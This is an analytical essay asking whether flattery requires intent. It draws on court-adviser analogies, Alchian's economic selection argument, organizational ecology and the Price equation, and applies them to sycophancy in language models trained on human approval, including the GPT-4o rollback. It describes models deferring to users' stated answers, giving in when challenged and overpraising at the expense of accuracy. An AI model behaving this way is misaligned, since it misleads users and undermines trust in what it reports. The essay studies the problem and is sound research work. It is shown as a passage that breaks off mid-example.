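# Selection without intent as an explanation of flattering behaviour

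## Flattery, intent and selection: what has to be explained

Flattery is praise or agreement that exceeds what the speaker has reason to believe and that tends to please its target. People usually explain it by motive, since the flatterer wants something from the person he flatters. Another explanation is selection, a process in which some variants persist or spread more than others because of their effects. Selection can fill a court or a company with flatterers even if nobody in it set out to flatter. The question of whether motive or selection explains flattery now also arises for language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models often give users the answers they would like to hear, and developers train the models partly on human approval.

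Suppose two advisers tell a ruler that his plan for a war is brilliant, when a competent person in either post could see that it is poor. One adviser wants to be chancellor and has worked out that praise will get him there. The other is agreeable by temperament. He has praised every plan since he arrived, and he still has his post because the ruler dismissed the colleagues who spoke candidly. The first adviser's goal is enough to explain his praise. The second adviser's praise takes more explaining. The dismissals explain why the council includes an agreeable man, but not how he became agreeable.

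### Does flattery need a purpose?

Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, one of the few modern philosophical papers on the subject, argue that flattery requires intent. They describe it as excessive praise whose purpose is to create a favourable attitude towards the flatterer, and they hold that it is always disingenuous. On their account, the same words can be flattery in one setting and not in another. A host who lists a guest's degrees and awards is introducing her if he does it before her public lecture, but flattering her if he does it at a private dinner. Even a true compliment can be flattery, because the flatterer spoke only in the hope of gain and would have used a false compliment just as readily, so the listener learns nothing about her merits.

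That argument supports the purpose requirement less than it seems to. The compliment is empty because it would have been given whatever the merits were, and this is as true of the agreeable adviser as of the ambitious one. Eylon and Heyd partly concede this in a footnote, where they find a similar unreliability in the flatterer who does not know why he grovels.

Eylon and Heyd also separate two types of flatterer, which they treat as the ends of a spectrum. The manipulative flatterer coolly plans to gain a particular benefit. The obsequious flatterer is partly sincere and does not fully understand his own motives. They take the contrast from Aristotle, who calls a man obsequious if he pleases to excess with "no end in view" and a flatterer if he is after his own advantage. The agreeable adviser looks like Aristotle's obsequious man. He fits Eylon and Heyd's obsequious type less well, because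 that type wants personal attention and appreciation in return, which the agreeable adviser need not want.

Dictionary definitions also tend to include a purpose. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compares five dictionaries' entries for "sycophancy" and related words, and all five mention gain or self-seeking somewhere. Several allow for exceptions, though. In the Cambridge entry the insincere praise is "usually" for advantage, in the Oxford one it is "especially" to get something, and the Dictionary.com entry covers flattery that is "self-seeking or servile".

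It is better to leave purpose out of the general definition of flattery. If purpose were included, the agreeable adviser could not flatter, whatever he said, and the definition would rule out flattery without intent before anyone had looked at a court or a model. The narrower case, motivated flattery, is flattery that the speaker produces because he wants approval or what approval brings. The drawback of this choice is that Eylon and Heyd's true compliment no longer counts as flattery, because it does not exceed what the speaker has reason to believe.

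Insincerity stays out for a similar reason. A speaker is insincere when he holds one judgement and voices another. The ambitious adviser probably does this. The agreeable adviser may have talked himself into admiring the plan, and his praise would still go beyond anything he has reason to believe. (Whether a language model holds back a different judgement is a matter for experiment.)

### Three things that go by the name of intent

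Someone who says that an adviser "meant to win favour" may mean that he wants approval, that he believes praise will bring it, or that he praises because of this want and this belief. Only the third makes his flattery motivated, and it does not follow from the other two. Suppose the agreeable adviser would like to be chancellor and knows that the ruler promotes admirers. He has both the want and the belief, but neither is why he praises the plan. He would have praised it anyway, as he has praised every other plan.

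The philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of action on the gap between having a reason for an act and acting for that reason. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a person can have a reason for an act and perform it, but for some other reason. Davidson concluded that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the act. Even causation is not quite enough, as his example of a climber shows. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slips, but he does not let go on purpose. An adviser whose longing for promotion makes him babble compliments out of nerves is in much the same position. The want and the belief have to cause the act in the right way, and it is difficult to say what that way is.

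We can't learn any of this from the praise alone, but we can learn it from how the praise changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural test of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

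If both advisers are promised promotion whatever they say about the war, the ambitious one no longer has a reason to praise the plan, but the agreeable one keeps praising it.

The test has two limits. First, people often act for several reasons at once. Alice, in another of the paper's examples, gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would have been enough. The test therefore has to guarantee the whole set of outcomes. An adviser who flatters for promotion and a seat at the ruler's table may not stop when only the promotion is guaranteed. Second, Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition matches the agent's own reasons only on the assumption that the agent adapts well to changed circumstances. An ambitious man can go on flattering from habit after he has what he wanted. Praise that stops when approval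 is certain is therefore fairly good evidence of a motive, but continued praise is weaker evidence that there was none.

### How developers make an assistant

To build an assistant, developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular role as an assistant. All the later training that turns it into one is called post-training.

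Post-training usually begins with examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, that the base model learns to imitate. Next, human raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such pairs to score responses, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the step called preference training, the assistant then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some developers train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that some add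 a stage of training on tasks with verifiable answers.

How much preference training changes the assistant depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or sampling favours high-scoring responses over those the base model would have produced.

The raters, then, are in roughly the same position as the ruler, and like him they need not want flattery. OpenAI described a case of this kind. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The small group of users who tried the update before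 its release had seemed to like it.

The comparison with the court is inexact in one important way. A ruler who dismisses candid advisers does not change those who remain, so he can only choose among existing temperaments and ambitions. Preference training discards responses and changes the model that wrote them, so it could in principle produce a new disposition. Much of the dispute is about whether that disposition would resemble the agreeable adviser's temperament or the ambitious adviser's plan.

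### Sycophancy in a model

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view, or to overpraise, at the expense of accuracy. An experimental design in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. A model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the experimenters repeat the question with "I think the answer is B" in front of it.

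Deference is a shift towards an answer because the prompt contains someone's claim for it. Capitulation occurs when a model answers correctly but drops its answer after a reply such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Overpraise can occur without either, since a model can praise a user's essay lavishly and still reject its thesis. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. If a model agrees with a falsehood because it lacks the relevant information, the error is merely ignorance. To exclude such errors, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) restricts its analysis to questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

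Some scholars reject the word "sycophancy" altogether. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, trace it back to the Athenian *sykophantes*, an informer who denounced others, often falsely, under the laws on exporting figs. They observe that a sycophant remained a person acting with a purpose through every later change of meaning. Language models have no interests and no idea of advantage, they argue, so "complacent" describes them better. The etymology shows what the word has implied about people, but it cannot show that models lack motives, which Germani and Spitale assume. Changing the label would not settle that question. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by whether affirming the user displaces independent judgement, without mentioning motive or factual error.

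### How alike is alike enough?

Whether a trained model is the same sort of thing as a human flatterer depends on how closely the two have to match. Two things are functionally equivalent if they play the same role, and there are three grades of functional equivalence.

The weakest grade is the same behaviour under the conditions of selection. We can test for this by putting both parties in situations like those in which selection happened and comparing what they say. The two advisers pass easily, since they give the same ruler the same praise for the same plan. For a model, the situations are prompts like those the raters judged, in which a user has let slip what answer he hopes for.

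A stronger grade of intent requires the flatterer to keep seeking approval when praise no longer wins it. Suppose the ruler dies and his successor rewards blunt criticism. The ambitious adviser starts criticising within the week, while the agreeable one keeps praising and loses his post. An experimenter can run a similar test on a model by indicating that the user values correction, or that nobody will rate the answer. But the model may turn critical only because it treats the prompt as an instruction, just as a man may adjust his tone to the mood of a room without wanting anything from the people in it.

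The third and strictest grade therefore requires the same kind of inner cause. Cognitive scientists met this problem long ago when comparing minds with computer programs. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* points out that rival programs can produce identical behaviour, so evidence for one over another has to concern the states between input and output. The test for flattery is to find an internal state that represents the listener's approval, change it while leaving the rest alone, and see whether the praise changes too. Nobody can do this to a human adviser, but it is partly feasible with a model, because researchers can read and alter its internal activations. Yang and colleagues found a direction in the activations of each of three models that they could use to turn sycophancy up or down, but they derived it from the contrast between agreeing and disagreeing answers. It causes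 agreement, as an agreeable temperament does in a person, and further evidence would be needed to show that it represents a wish for approval.

### Four answers

There are four answers to how a model trained on approval compares with the two advisers. The first and boldest is that selection makes motive irrelevant. The agreement that survives will look as if it aimed at approval whatever produced it, so it is enough to give an as-if explanation, which treats a thing as though it pursued a goal without claiming that it has one. The second is more cautious and close to the position of *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025). It holds that selection gives agreement a function (the past effect that explains why it persisted) but no motive. The third, contrary to both, is that selection can produce a motive, since a model that worked out what each rater wanted and aimed at it might score better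 than one with a fixed habit of agreeing. The fourth is that approval never selected much of the agreement. Yang and colleagues found sycophancy largely in place before preference training began, and Yao and colleagues found deference, though very little capitulation, in every base model they tested.

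## Alchian's argument: markets can select behaviour that nobody intended

In a classic economics paper, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that competition can fill an industry with firms that suit their market, whatever their owners intended. He was responding to a dispute over whether businessmen reason as textbooks describe, comparing the cost of producing one more unit with the revenue from selling it and expanding until the two are equal. Richard Lester rejected the theory because he held that businessmen do not reason this way, while Fritz Machlup defended it on the grounds that they do. Alchian later told a conference that both positions were irrelevant, as Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, a history of the paper.

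### Why "maximize profit" is no guide to action

Alchian started from an argument by the economist Gerhard Tintner. A firm that acts under uncertainty chooses a range of possible profits, each with some probability, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose a firm can launch a new product, which will earn either nothing or 300, or keep the old one, which will earn either 100 or 140, with equal chances in each case. The new product has the higher average (150 against 120) but also the larger spread. Alchian calls it "nonsensical" to ask which of two such choices is the maximum. The owner can find out which product would have earned more only after making the decision.

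Alchian argued that maximizing average profit instead would not solve the problem, because an average ignores the spread of possible profits, which is where the uncertainty lies. He accepted that it makes sense to ask which range of outcomes an owner would prefer, though he thought economists were still looking for a satisfactory way to answer. The word "nonsensical" is too strong, because an owner who knows how much risk he will accept does have a rule to follow. But he has no assurance that the rule will earn him more than his rivals, and the rest of Alchian's argument depends only on that gap between aim and result.

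Alchian argues that the market selects firms by realized positive profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their aims or reasoning. This is a weaker test than maximum profit, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares it to a race in which the fastest runner wins the prize even if everybody loafs.

### The travellers who left Chicago

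Alchian first left out all reasoning and motive to see how much results alone could explain. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has filling stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. The remaining travellers were only lucky, though we might call them wise or far-sighted. If the fuel then moves to another road, the traffic moves too without any traveller changing course, because some of the stranded travellers can now set off again.

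Plants that grow on the sunny side of a building are a similar case. They grow there because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, not because the plants want the light. Alchian says the environment has "adopted" such a plant, though the plant may seem to have adapted itself to the environment.

In these cases, the economist predicts the make-up of a group. Suppose that wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells an investigator that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm in the industry ends up using less labour, as the theory predicts. Alchian concluded that individual motive and foresight are sufficient but not necessary for such a result.

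Motive is sufficient only when combined with foresight good enough to act on. On Alchian's own account of uncertainty, a firm can want profits badly and still fail, and he says that even perfect knowledge of the past would not show it which actions will be profitable. It is safer to claim that neither motive nor foresight is necessary, and that is the claim that matters for flattery.

### Luck, imitation and trial and error

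A firm can last a century by luck. Alchian illustrated this with a game that he took from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the loser of the first toss has drawn level. By Alchian's figures, a hundred-odd pairs are still playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand. (A pair's chance of lasting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so a hundredfold increase in time leaves about a tenth as many pairs.) Nothing about the remaining pairs explains why they lasted. In the same way, we cannot infer a firm's skill from its long life until we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

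Alchian treated firms that act by coin toss as an extreme case. He thought real firms act with purpose, mainly by imitating others. Firms that cannot work out what will be profitable copy whatever the successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or the "proper" advertising policy. Copying also protects managers, who would have no excuse if a decision of their own went wrong. Some firms copy badly, and occasionally the mistake is an improvement that others then copy.

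Alchian was more doubtful about trial and error. It leads a firm to the best available policy only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and every step on the way is an improvement. He pictured a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first. In a changing market, a firm cannot even compare one trial with another because conditions differ each time. It learns only whether it is still in business.

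Imitation complicates the contrast between the ambitious adviser and the agreeable one. A newcomer to the council might notice that the longest-serving men all speak warmly of the ruler's plans, and start doing the same because he thinks that is how councillors talk. He has part of what we mean by intent, because he wants to keep his post, but it has not occurred to him that praise is what keeps him there.

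### Where the argument came from

Alchian's vocabulary is biological, but Levallois traces his reasoning to statistics. Alchian learned the subject in 1938 from W. Allen Wallis, who taught the methods of Ronald Fisher. Fisher, the leading statistician of the time and a founder of modern evolutionary theory, treated natural selection as a change in the statistics of a population. After the war Alchian studied the cost of building aircraft at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force. Engineers predicted this cost using curves on which it fell by about a fifth each time output doubled. Alchian tested the curves on 22 types of aircraft and found that, for a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were wrong by 25 per cent on average. He concluded that nobody could choose reliably between two programmes unless they differed by more than the error in the estimates.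 The 1950 paper opens with much the same point about firms.

Levallois finds a second analogy in the paper, with the physics of gases. Each molecule in a gas moves erratically, but the gas as a whole has a stable temperature and pressure. Alchian said in a footnote that his argument's similarity to statistical mechanics was no coincidence. In 1949 he described the paper to Milton Friedman, who was refereeing it, as an attempt to bring the methods of statistical mechanics and evolutionary biology into economics. The gas analogy makes it clearer than the biological one why Alchian could predict so much about an industry and so little about a firm, since knowing the temperature of a gas doesn't let anyone predict where a particular molecule will go next.

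### Friedman's "as if" and Becker's budgets

Friedman soon used selection for a different purpose, to help validate the hypothesis that firms maximize their expected returns. In a 1953 essay, which Manne and Zywicki (2014) quote at length in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, he argued that firms behave "as if" they were rationally maximizing those returns and knew all the relevant costs and demand. A firm's decisions may really come from habit or chance, but the firm prospers and can expand when they match the rational ones, and it loses resources when they do not.

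Economists often conflate Alchian's argument with Friedman's, but Alchian claimed less. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a set of papers on evolution and business strategy points out that he expected selection to produce only relatively superior firms, whereas Friedman argued for optimal ones. Manne and Zywicki present Alchian's paper as a justification for modelling firms as if they were rational, and Levallois writes that on Alchian's view industries would tend in time to consist only of maximizing firms. Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" if he expects firms to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen. He also did not think it necessary to suppose that each firm acts as if it knew the economist's principles, just as physicists do not suppose that atoms know the laws of nature. In another footnote, he allowed that readers could take his argument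 as a reason why the textbook model predicts well, but added that this had its dangers.

Friedman's own examples show how little we can learn about motive from an as-if explanation. He compared businessmen to leaves and to billiard players, none of whom work through the mathematics that would describe what they do. *A Tale of Two Classics* notes that different processes lie behind such cases. The billiard player's shots were shaped by long practice, while the firm remains because its rivals failed. A more important difference for flattery is that the billiard player wants to pot the ball, while a leaf wants nothing. Since the same as-if language fits them both, its success in predicting an adviser's praise would not tell us whether he wants the ruler's approval.

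Gary Becker made a third argument in a 1962 article on irrational behaviour. According to Langlois's *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (2009), Becker tried to derive the law of demand, which holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises, from the limits of consumers' budgets, without assuming that consumers are rational. Suppose households with 60 to spend divide the money at random between bread and other goods. If a loaf costs 1, a household can buy from 0 to 60 loaves, and the average is 30. If the price doubles, it can buy at most 30, and the average falls to 15. Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, partly because he still assumed that consumers take prices as given.

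In Becker's argument, a change in price alters what each household can buy, but the same households remain throughout. Praise could become more common at a ruler's court in the same way. If etiquette forbade advisers to criticise a plan to the ruler's face, even advisers who picked their remarks at random would praise his plans more often, and he would not have to dismiss anyone.

### Penrose's objection and Winter's conditions

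In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked the use of biological analogies in the theory of the firm, mainly because they leave out deliberate action. She argued that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them essentially unexplained, and that they are far easier to understand as attempts by people to do something. Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, finds that she also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias like that of social Darwinism.

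Manne and Zywicki treat a firm's existence as some evidence that it is relatively efficient, and so as a reason for regulators to hesitate before interfering. Borel's coin-tossers show how weak that evidence can be. Similarly, an adviser's long career at court does not show that he gives good advice, or even that he is good at flattery.

In his 1953 reply to Penrose, Alchian said that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". An earlier draft had contained no biology, and he had added it because readers thought it would help. Levallois suspects that this was an easy way out, but the reply is fair on the analogy, since the example of the Chicago travellers works without genes. Alchian had also said repeatedly that he was not denying purposeful behaviour. But his reply does not answer Penrose's other point. Selection can explain why one kind of firm remains, but not why anyone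 founded a firm of that kind. If an adviser invents a new compliment to suit the ruler's vanity, the ruler's pleasure may explain why the compliment caught on at court, but the adviser's purpose explains why he thought of it.

Alchian also did not say what keeps a firm's behaviour the same from one year to the next, as genes do for an organism. Levallois lists Penrose and Sidney Winter among the critics who thought this a serious weakness. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, applied the criticism to Friedman. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter as trying to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour firms that maximize. This criticism comes down to three conditions.

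For a market to select a behaviour, success must come from a stable trait. Friedman said that a firm's decisions might come from "random chance", but a firm that guessed well this year will only guess again next year, so its profits don't come from anything that will recur. The trait must also persist as the firm hires new managers and moves into new markets. A rule of thumb that worked in one shop may not outlast its founder. Successful firms must also grow. If the owners of a profitable firm spend all the profits on themselves, the firm stays the same size and its way of doing business doesn't spread.

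Alchian's examples meet these conditions to different degrees. His travellers have a stable trait because each keeps to one road. They do not multiply, but the road with fuel ends up with all the traffic because everyone else has stopped. Growth therefore matters most where the losers are slow to disappear. Borel's coin-tossers lack the necessary trait, since the pairs that last have nothing in common that made them last. Winter and Richard Nelson later proposed decision rules as a suitable trait for real firms. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, these rules determine what each firm does at any given time, and the firm also searches for better ones.

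### Advisers who compete for a patron

At court, the ruler's favour plays the role that profit plays in a market. Suppose a ruler starts with 100 advisers. Eighty are candid and criticise his plans, while 10 who are agreeable by temperament and 10 who are ambitious praise them. Each year he keeps nine in ten of those who praise and half of those who criticise, and he fills no vacancies. After five years he has about 14 advisers, of whom about 12 praise everything. Flatterers have gone from a fifth of the council to more than four-fifths, although no adviser has changed his behaviour.

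Alchian's argument supports this kind of prediction, which holds up well without any information about motives. If an investigator asked the advisers whether they had become more flattering under this ruler, they would correctly say no. The prediction does depend on which advisers the ruler started with. Alchian distinguished the probability that a kind of behaviour appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared. If all 100 advisers had been candid and none had changed, the same policy of dismissal would have left the ruler with three critics.

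About six of the remaining flatterers are agreeable and six are ambitious, the same proportion as at the start. The ruler keeps or dismisses people for what they say, and the two groups say the same things from different motives, so five years of selection have not separated them, and a longer reign would not either.

Suppose a successor who prefers criticism takes over and keeps nine in ten critics and half of those who praise. This is like moving the fuel to another road in Alchian's example. If no adviser changes his behaviour, the remaining critics will gradually take over what is left of the council. But if the ambitious advisers switch to criticism at once, after five more years they will make up about two-thirds of the survivors, and almost all the agreeable advisers will have gone. Selection under changing tastes can therefore favour people who pursue approval over people with a fixed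 habit of praise. Alchian's theory allows for both outcomes because it covers firms that stick to their ways and firms that adapt, but we cannot tell from it which kind a given survivor is. To calculate the second outcome, we had to assume that the ambitious advisers would switch.

The agreeable adviser's habit of praise and the ambitious adviser's aim of getting ahead are both stable traits. The condition that success must come from a stable trait therefore does not settle whether flattery is intended.

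Alchian's argument therefore supports the weakest grade of functional equivalence, the same behaviour under the conditions of selection. Even under those conditions the match may be rough, because an adviser has to please only a little more than his rivals do. Whether the two would still behave alike under a new patron depends on how easily they change, which may differ greatly between an official in an organization with settled routines and a language model altered directly by training on rewards.

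## Organizational ecology: yes-men can accumulate although nobody changes

In the 1970s, scholars of organizations mostly explained change by adaptation, in which managers notice that their surroundings have changed and reorganize in response. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed selection as an alternative. They argued that organizations are under strong pressure to stay as they are, so a population of them changes largely because new ones open and old ones fail. If burger bars have replaced the formal restaurants in a town, on this view the restaurants probably closed and other people opened the burger bars. Sociologists call this approach organizational ecology.

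Several internal pressures make it hard for a firm to change. It cannot recover what it spent on specialized machinery and training, its managers hear only part of what is going on, and any reorganization threatens departments that will fight it. Licensing laws and customers' expectations add pressure from outside. Together, these pressures explain why a firm behaves this year much as it did last year, which Alchian's argument about markets leaves unexplained.

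### How selection can favour rigidity

Inertia was a premise in the 1977 paper, but in 1984 Hannan and Freeman derived it from an evolutionary argument, which is why Hannan calls it a theorem in *Research*, a summary of his own career. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the steps in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*. Customers, investors and staff prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions, sometimes even at the expense of efficiency. For example, Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle service, and on 12 June 1961 it put on an extra aircraft for a single passenger. To be this dependable, an organization has to do things the same way each time, which it achieves through formal goals and standard routines. But staff acquire an interest in those routines and defend them. The public's preference for reliable organizations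 therefore produces rigid ones, although nobody wanted rigidity.

Hannan and Freeman call an organization inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than conditions around it change, so an inert organization can still change. They also distinguish an organization's core (its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and broad marketing strategy) from its periphery. They predict that core changes are rare, especially in old and large organizations, and dangerous, because an organization becomes less reliable while it reorganizes.

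Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) later treated the argument more formally in *The evolution of inertia*. Their main theorem is that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time. In an open population, a steady supply of flexible newcomers could keep the median down.

This seems to conflict with the case of the ruler whose successor preferred criticism, where advisers who could switch outlasted those who could not. The two cases differ in how hard it is to change. Hannan and Freeman assume that change is slow and disruptive, so an organization may fail partway through it or finish after conditions have changed again. If change is quick and easy, selection is much less likely to favour rigidity.

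### A test on American airlines

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on the US airline industry, where the government had controlled entry, exit and prices for forty years until it deregulated on 24 October 1978. They followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985, leaving out 42 others because they lacked data on size. They recorded a change of strategy whenever an airline went from carrying one kind of load to several, or the reverse, and whenever it diversified into a new pattern of businesses or sold off a whole class of subsidiaries. They found 89 such changes and 62 failures, counting takeovers by other companies as failures.

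The results did not fit the theory well. Airlines that had changed their strategy more often were not significantly more likely to fail. As predicted, older airlines were less likely to make some kinds of change, but the best predictor of a change was having made the same kind before. After deregulation, airlines became less likely to make three of the four kinds of change, or two of the four once Kelly and Amburgey allowed for each airline's history.

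Kelly and Amburgey count this last result against inertia theory, because they expected the theory to predict more change when the environment changes. That reading is questionable, since airlines that changed little while their industry was transformed fit Hannan and Freeman's definition of inertia rather well. The result on failure is a better objection, but it is based on only 62 failures, and the estimates are imprecise. One kind of change was estimated to increase failure, with a standard error more than three-quarters as large as the effect, so real harm could have gone undetected. The number of airlines founded and the number failing both rose sharply after deregulation, though the failure rate did not. The industry's membership was therefore changing quickly while its existing members were changing their strategies less.

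Other evidence shows that organizations can adapt and benefit. *Between a rock and a hard place* examined savings and loan associations in California, which had to change or fail because of new technology, economic shifts and new regulation. Most of the changes they made improved their financial performance, and one harmed it. The paper had proposed that change helps when it responds to a dramatic shift in conditions and builds on what the organization already does well. Ecologists can accept this by separating the harm caused by the disruption of changing from the benefit of the new arrangement, which may outweigh it. But then the theory no longer predicts that selection, rather than adaptation, will account for most of the change in a population, so researchers have to measure how much each contributes.

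### From organizations to advisers

Hannan and Freeman wrote about organizations, so applying their theory to individual advisers extends it. Most of their reasons for expecting inertia do not apply to advisers. An adviser has no machinery to write off, and he can change what he says about the war within a few hours. The reasoning about populations still applies, as long as each adviser keeps his habits for a while.

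In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider made a similar argument about employees. In his attraction-selection-attrition account, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out to fit badly leave. The workforce becomes more uniform as a result, and Schneider held that an organization's character comes from the people who remain.

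The tests of this account are suggestive at best. *People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organizations and chose differently. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which is weak support for the idea that different sorts of people are drawn to different places. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people in five organizations and found that the link between personality and intending to leave depended on occupation as well as organization. The study measured intentions to leave, not actual departures. The role of occupation also complicates Schneider's account, because the members of a war council may resemble each other simply because they are all generals, whatever the ruler does.

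### A council that fills its vacancies

Suppose a ruler has 100 advisers, of whom 30 are agreeable and praise his plans while 70 are candid and criticise them. Each year he keeps 90 per cent of the agreeable advisers and 60 per cent of the candid ones. He fills the vacancies, without regard to type, from a pool of candidates of whom 30 per cent are agreeable.

After the first year's dismissals, 27 agreeable and 42 candid advisers remain. About 9 of the 31 replacements are agreeable, so the council now has about 36 agreeable advisers. If there are *a* agreeable advisers this year, there will be 0.81*a* + 12 next year. The number stops rising at 12/0.19, or about 63, where roughly 6 agreeable advisers leave and 6 new ones arrive each year.

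The figure of 63 can be derived more simply from how long advisers serve. An agreeable adviser lasts ten years on average, and a candid one lasts two and a half. For every 3 agreeable recruits there are 7 candid ones, but the 3 serve a total of 30 years and the 7 only 17.5. At any moment, agreeable advisers therefore hold 30 of every 47.5 posts, or about 63 in every 100. Because most recruits are candid, the ruler's dismissals cannot raise that share any further, and more than a third of his advisers go on criticising him however long he reigns.

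That limit disappears if new recruits have the same mix as the advisers who survive each round of dismissals. This could happen if the survivors recommend people like themselves, or if candid candidates hear about the council and stop applying. The ratio of agreeable to candid advisers then grows by half every year, because agreeable advisers survive at 1.5 times the rate of candid ones (0.9 against 0.6).

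| Year | Agreeable advisers, fixed pool | Agreeable advisers, hiring copies survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 39 |
| 2 | 41 | 49 |
| 5 | 52 | 76 |
| 10 | 59 | 96 |
| Long run | 63 | 100 |

Nobody in either version changes what he says, and the ruler need not have wanted flatterers. He may have found the candid men tiresome, or thought them wrong, and dismissed them one at a time for reasons that seemed good to him.

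### Separating replacement from change within persons

Real councils are messier, because some advisers leave while others change their tune. An equation that George Price, a population geneticist, published in 1970 separates the two:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here the trait *z* is 1 for an adviser who praises and 0 for one who criticises. The fitness *w* is an adviser's contribution to next year's group, measured here as his chance of keeping his post, and w̄ is its average. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the proportion who praise. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures whether those who praise are more likely to stay. The last term, E(w × Δz), averages each adviser's own change of behaviour, weighted by his chance of staying.

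In the first year of the example, the average chance of staying is 0.69. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 0.063. Dividing by 0.69 gives 0.091, so the dismissals alone raise the proportion who praise by 9.1 percentage points, from 30 to 39.1 per cent of those who remain. The last term is zero because nobody has changed. This form of the equation does not include recruits, so we add them separately. They lower the figure by 2.8 points, to the 36.3 per cent we had before.

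Now suppose that 6 of the 42 candid survivors start to praise the ruler's plans, so that 33 of the 69 survivors praise them before any hiring. The covariance is unchanged, but the last term is now 0.06, which adds another 8.7 percentage points after dividing by 0.69. A visitor would see only that praise had become much more common, but in the equation about half of the increase comes from dismissals and half from men who changed.

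The equation is true of any group by arithmetic, so it does not explain why either term has the value it has. A positive covariance might arise because the ruler prefers well-born advisers and the well-born happen to be polite. The last term covers a man who has learned that praise is rewarded, but also one who has picked up the manners of those around him. A zero in that term does not show that the survivors lack motives, since a man who flattered for gain from his first day has not changed. Within these limits, the equation is useful well beyond courts, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis of preference training also depends on a covariance, between agreement and reward.

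### Workers who shade their reports

Economists have a rival account in which the same people stay and adjust what they say. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can estimate it more accurately the harder he works, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever find out the true number, she can reward accuracy only by paying the worker according to how close his estimate comes to hers. This encourages effort, because a careful estimate tends to be closer to hers than a careless one.

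The problem arises when the worker has some idea of what the boss thinks. Suppose he calculates that a project will cost 100 and gathers from her remarks that she expects 140. Assume he has no other information, and that the errors in his calculation, in her estimate and in his reading of her remarks are independent, with variances in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5. As evidence about the true cost, his calculation has an error variance of 1 and her remarks have an error variance of 4 + 5 = 9, so he should give her remarks a weight of one tenth. His honest estimate is 104. But his pay depends on guessing her figure. As a guide to that figure, his calculation has an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and her remarks also have an error variance of 5, so he should weight the two equally and report 120.

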